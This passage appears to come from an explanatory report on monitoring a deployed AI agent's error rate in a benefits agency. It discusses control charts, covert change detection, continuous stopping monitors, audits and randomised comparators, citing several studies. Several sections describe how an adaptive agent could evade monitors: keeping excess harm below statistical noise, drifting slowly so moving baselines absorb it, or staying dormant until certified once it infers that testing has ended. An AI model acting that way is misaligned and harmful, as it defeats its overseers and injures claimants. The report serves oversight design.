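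Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore multiplies the worst-case damage by about three when the agent can adapt, whereas it adds only a fixed number of cases to the delay when the rise in harm has a fixed size. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) extends the analysis to separate observations. It proves that if the harm shrinks fast enough as the operator makes false alarms rarer, the average delay becomes comparable to the time between false alarms, and Lorden's logarithmic formula no longer applies. The operator can then hardly use the chart to tell a harmful agent from a normal one, although the harm per case is also very small.

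A similar result holds in covert communication, where the amount a sender can transmit unnoticed grows with the square root of the transmission's length. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (Bouette, Luzzi and Wang, 2024) reports that this square-root law may not hold when the eavesdropper is uncertain about the background noise. For the agency, the background noise is the ordinary error rate, which is never known exactly.

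### What an uncertain baseline adds

Suppose the agency's baseline of 1% could be wrong by 5%, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.95% to 1.05%. An agent could then cause 5% more bad outcomes than normal and still match a rate the agency considers plausible.

| Cases | Expected bad outcomes | One standard deviation | 5% error in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 40,000 | 400 | 20 | 20 |
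| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 500 |

Below about 40,000 cases, chance hides more harm than uncertainty about the baseline does. Above that, uncertainty about the baseline hides more, and the hidden share stays at five in 10,000 however many cases there are. Estimating a baseline to within 5% (one standard error) takes about 400 past errors, or 400 working days of the agency's audits. An allowance for overdispersion also hides a fixed share of cases. If the agency accepts that offices' error rates may differ by 5% for unknown reasons, it also accepts 500 unexplained errors in a million cases.

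An operator can create this gap deliberately by tolerating a fixed margin above the baseline. Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, analysed offences that may be accidents, such as leaving some income off a tax return. The tax office can't tell whether one omission was deliberate, but in his model it knows how often honest people make the mistake. If it punishes only people whose long-run frequency exceeds that rate by a fixed margin, someone can offend at half the margin forever and almost always go unpunished. With no margin at all, it will keep punishing honest people. Rubinstein's solution is a margin that shrinks slowly as the record grows:

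margin after t cases = √(2k × p(1 − p) × log log t / t)

Here p is the accident rate and k is any number above 1. With p = 1% and k close to 1, the margin allows about 21 extra errors after 10,000 cases and about 230 after a million, so it stays close to the square-root limit. With this margin, an honest person is punished only a finite number of times, and nobody can improve their long-run average result by offending.

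The last part depends on people fearing punishment and caring about the long run. Nobody knows whether the prospect of suspension would deter an AI agent in this way. The shrinking margin is still useful to an operator who only intends to stop the agent, because it doesn't leave a permanent allowance for harm.

### Learning and slow change can look alike

The operator also has to decide whether to let the baseline move. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five AI agents that answered 50 questions and learned from one another. The right answers to ten of the questions kept changing. At each step, the researchers condensed the agents' answers into a single number and plotted it on a Shewhart chart. With limits based on an early period, ordinary learning set off repeated false alarms. Basing the limits on the latest 200 steps mostly stopped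 the alarms.

They then had one agent give wrong answers more and more often. The chart with moving limits gave clear alarms when the increase was abrupt. When it was gradual, the limits moved with the agents' answers and the chart gave little sign of trouble. The other agents' accuracy declined slowly and settled at a lower level.

Helm and colleagues proved parts of this under stated assumptions. If the plotted values are independent and their average shifts once, the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate when the window contains only values from after the shift. With further assumptions about how wrong answers spread, a slow enough change can move the whole group by any amount up to a ceiling while barely raising the chance of an alarm. They also proved that, with a fixed baseline, a large enough legitimate change makes a false alarm almost certain.

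Helm and colleagues also state that a fixed baseline detects harmful drift, but their proof doesn't cover that claim, and the square-root limit rules it out for very small drifts. Their broadest claim, that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate change and detect every adversary, is a conjecture. They acknowledge that their independence assumption doesn't hold in practice or even in their own simulation.

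A CUSUM doesn't solve the problem if its baseline moves. As Helm and colleagues explain, a baseline fitted to recent data absorbs the change before the sum can grow. Suppose the agency's error rate rises each month by 2% of its current value, so that it doubles in about three years. If the agency refits the baseline every month to the month before, the baseline will always be only 2% too low, a gap of 0.4 errors in the first month's 2,000 audits.

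The conflict is milder for the agency than for these simulated agents. The chart used on them tracked behaviour, so any change in behaviour, good or bad, moved it. The agency counts decisions that an auditor finds wrong, so an agent can correctly learn a new rule without raising the count. The conflict returns when the claims get harder, because the expected number of errors then has to rise. The agency should keep its original baseline alongside the current one and require someone to explain the gap between them with measured changes in the claims.

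### Harm that starts after the test

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) examines how little a test before release can guarantee about an agent's later behavior. In the basic setting, an agent that passes receives an irrevocable certificate, and nobody inspects its later work. Some harmful influences stay completely inactive until the agent is certified. An agent under such an influence produces the same test record as a normal agent, so it passes any test just as often.

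If a normal agent passes with a probability of at least 1 − γ, the expected number of extra bad outcomes over the next H cases is at least

H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

where p is the normal rate and v is the rate once the influence is active. With a 95% chance of passing and a rise from 1% to 2%, that makes 95 extra bad outcomes in the next 10,000 cases and 9,500 in the next million. A longer or stricter test doesn't reduce this figure unless it also fails more normal agents.

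Singh ran the comparison in a simulated banking system. After 48 assessments, all of which ended in a certificate, each agent continued twice from the same point with the same four tasks, once with the influence active and once without it. There were 96 security violations in 192 tasks with the influence active, and none in 191 tasks without it.

The result holds only if the influence starts after the certificate is issued, so an operator might try to keep the end of the test secret. Such secrecy seems to be weak protection. In another of Singh's experiments, a language model received only unreliable hints about whether the test was still running. Its average estimate of the probability that the test had ended was 7% during the test and 74% afterwards. With uninformative hints, the averages were 14% and 49%.

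In all these experiments, the harm came from a separate controller that Singh had set up to cause it. The experiments are evidence about the limits of testing, but they don't show that AI agents wait for a certificate on their own.

### A monitor that keeps running

Singh also proved a more encouraging result for a monitor that keeps running while the agent is in use and can stop it permanently. The operator fixes a reference rate p₀, a number of cases H and a tolerable chance α of a false alarm. The monitor divides £1 equally among bets on H different rates above p₀, a finer version of the agency's mixture of five. It stops the agent when the bets' total value reaches £1/α.

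If the chance of a bad outcome never exceeds p₀ while nothing is wrong, the chance of a false alarm over the whole period is at most α. Whatever the agent does, and even if it can see the monitor's current total, the number of bad outcomes above the reference rate can't exceed

√(½H × (log(H/α) + (1 − p₀) / (4p₀))) + 1

as long as H is at least 8. The limit holds because the total depends only on how many bad outcomes have occurred in how many cases. An agent can choose when to cause them, but no ordering lets it exceed the limit without triggering the stop.

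For rare errors, the formula is much too cautious. With p₀ = 1% and α = 5%, it allows about 430 extra errors in 10,000 cases. Calculating the monitor's stopping point directly gives about 45 extra errors in 10,000 cases and about 480 in a million. Both figures are between four and five standard deviations, so a guarantee against every possible pattern requires a moderate allowance for extra errors.

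A test designed to detect a rise of one particular size offers no such guarantee. Suppose the agency ran a plain test for doubled odds, with no floor at zero and the same 5% chance of a false alarm. An agent with an error rate of 1.3% would probably never trigger it and would make 3,000 extra errors in a million cases.

Singh tested both kinds of monitor on a controller that knew the exact rule and saw the current total before every task. The test used 48 matched sets of runs, each with up to 24 tasks.

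| | No monitor | Mixture monitor | Monitor for one size of rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations per run | 12.00 | 3.81 | 4.71 |
| Tasks carried out per run | 24.00 | 12.21 | 16.69 |
| Runs stopped | 0 of 48 | 45 of 48 | 38 of 48 |

Violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 partly because fewer tasks were done. Without a monitor, violations occurred in half of the tasks. At that rate, 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations, so roughly 5.9 of the 8.2 prevented violations are due to stopping early. The other 2.3 are due to the controller holding back. It intervened in 99% of tasks without a monitor and 68% with the mixture.

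The controller also played imperfectly. Singh calculates that an ideal opponent would have achieved 5.62 violations per run against the mixture monitor. Neither monitor raised a false alarm in 48 runs without interference, but those runs contained no violations, so they are a weak test of how often the monitor would stop an agent that makes ordinary mistakes.

Short deployments get little protection because evidence has little time to build up. In Singh's test on recorded runs of four tasks, the mixture monitor would have reduced the average number of violations only from 2.00 to 1.56.

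The guarantee holds only if the verdicts are correct and complete, since every step of the proof uses them. The operator must also be able to stop the agent before it handles another case, and the stop must be permanent. If the agency restarted the monitor after every 10,000 cases, each restart would allow the agent another 45 errors, for a total of 4,500 in a million cases instead of 480.

The reference rate must also be right, so an uncertain baseline is still a problem even for this monitor. If the agent's normal rate is 1% and the agency registers 1.05% to be safe, it permits another 500 errors in a million on top of the square-root allowance. If it registers 0.95%, a normal agent loses the promised protection against being permanently stopped by mistake.

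### Counts that continue across versions

Giving every new version its own chart restarts the monitor each time. If 100 versions handle 10,000 cases each, and the standard deviation of each version's error count is 10, then 10 extra errors in a version are an excess of only one standard deviation on its chart. Across all 100 versions, that adds up to 1,000 extra errors. A combined count of the same million cases has a standard deviation of only 100, so the excess would be unmistakable. Keeping a separate chart for each medical practice has the same weakness, because the chart would have started afresh when Shipman changed practice.

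An operator should therefore carry the count over from one version to the next and combine the counts from copies that share a model. The operator still needs separate counts to catch local harm, and the limits on the combined count must be wide enough to allow for errors that cluster among copies.

### Records and audits outside the agent's reach

Independent records protect the assumption that all the others depend on. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends "silent monitoring" for tests of AI agents. The monitor doesn't question the agent, alter its inputs or rewards, or write findings to storage that the agent can access. Any other AI agents that help with the evaluation must not have access to the records either. With this separation, the findings no longer correct the agent's behaviour directly, so someone else has to be ready to stop it. The agent may still work out that a monitor exists,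 so the safeguards have to work even then.

Protected storage doesn't make a file complete, since a document that the agent never requested will still be missing. For a small random share of claims, auditors should collect the evidence again from the claimant, the employer or the tax office.

Random audits let the agency keep observing the agent with a tolerable amount of work, provided that the agent can't predict them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses games in which an inspector has a limited number of visits and the inspected party can count them. The inspector does better in these games by committing to a plan in advance. The agency can safely announce that it audits one decision in ten, because it draws the sample only after the decisions are made. The agent therefore can't use a count of past audits to predict whether an auditor will read its current decision.

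Audits are more likely to find a fault the longer it lasts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and recognises 80% of the faults in them. The chance of finding a particular fault is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% in one audit and 69% over three. The book recommends improving the detection rate rather than hiring more auditors. In its formula, doubling either has the same effect, so the advice holds only if improving the detection rate is cheaper.

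A fault that lasts only a few days may fall between checks. For checks at random times, Singh gives the chance of missing it as (1 − a/T)^K, where a is how long the fault lasts, T is the whole period and K is the number of checks. Ten checks in 100 days would miss a five-day fault about 60% of the time, and ten checks in 200 days would miss it about 78% of the time. Covering a longer period therefore helps only if the number of checks grows with it.

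### Assignment that the agent cannot change

Randomly assigning claims to the agent or a comparator removes most of the uncertainty about the baseline. Suppose a million claims go to the agent and a million to caseworkers, and reliable auditors check them all. If both groups have an error rate of 1%, the difference between their error counts has a standard deviation of about 140. A baseline from past records that might be wrong by 5% could be off by 500 errors. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of claims, because both counts come from the same period and mix of claims.

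Each claim must still count toward its original group, or the agent could improve its results by handing off hard claims, just as surgeons could improve theirs by refusing frail patients.

If an agent can adapt to the monitor, that is another reason not to use the same model as the comparator. The agent and the comparator might respond to the monitor in the same way, and the difference between their outcomes could stay near zero. Caseworkers are slower and more expensive, but they are a better comparator for this purpose.

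### Irreversible, delayed and uncounted harm

A monitor that counts bad outcomes can't raise an alarm until some have occurred. This is acceptable for wrong benefit decisions, which the agency can correct and compensate, but not for an action that could kill many people or destroy the only copy of a population register the first time it goes wrong. Singh also argues that detection after an irreversible event can't replace a reliable restriction on the action itself. For such actions, the agency has to limit what the agent can do or require approval beforehand.

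The square-root limit also takes no account of severity. The 100 extra bad outcomes that chance can hide in a million could be 100 small underpayments or 100 evictions. It helps to monitor the size of each error as well as the number of errors, and the worst kinds belong on the list of sentinel events.

When verdicts are long delayed, harm accumulates before the first one arrives. Suppose the agent also sets pension entitlements, and nobody discovers a mistake until the person retires. If the first verdicts arrive after three years, the agent will already have made 750,000 decisions. If its error rate is double the usual 1%, 7,500 extra decisions will be wrong. An early audit can find mistakes that are visible in the file, but not those that become apparent only later, such as those caused by a rule that the agency itself misunderstood.

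Harm that nobody counts is the hardest to limit, because better statistics don't help. Suppose the agent asks for so many documents that some people with valid claims give up. A withdrawn claim has no decision for an auditor to judge, so the error rate stays at 1% or even falls. The agency could count withdrawals by following up every application, including those withdrawn before a decision. But that would miss people who hear about the difficulties and never apply. To find them, the agency would have to suspect that they exist and survey people outside its own records.
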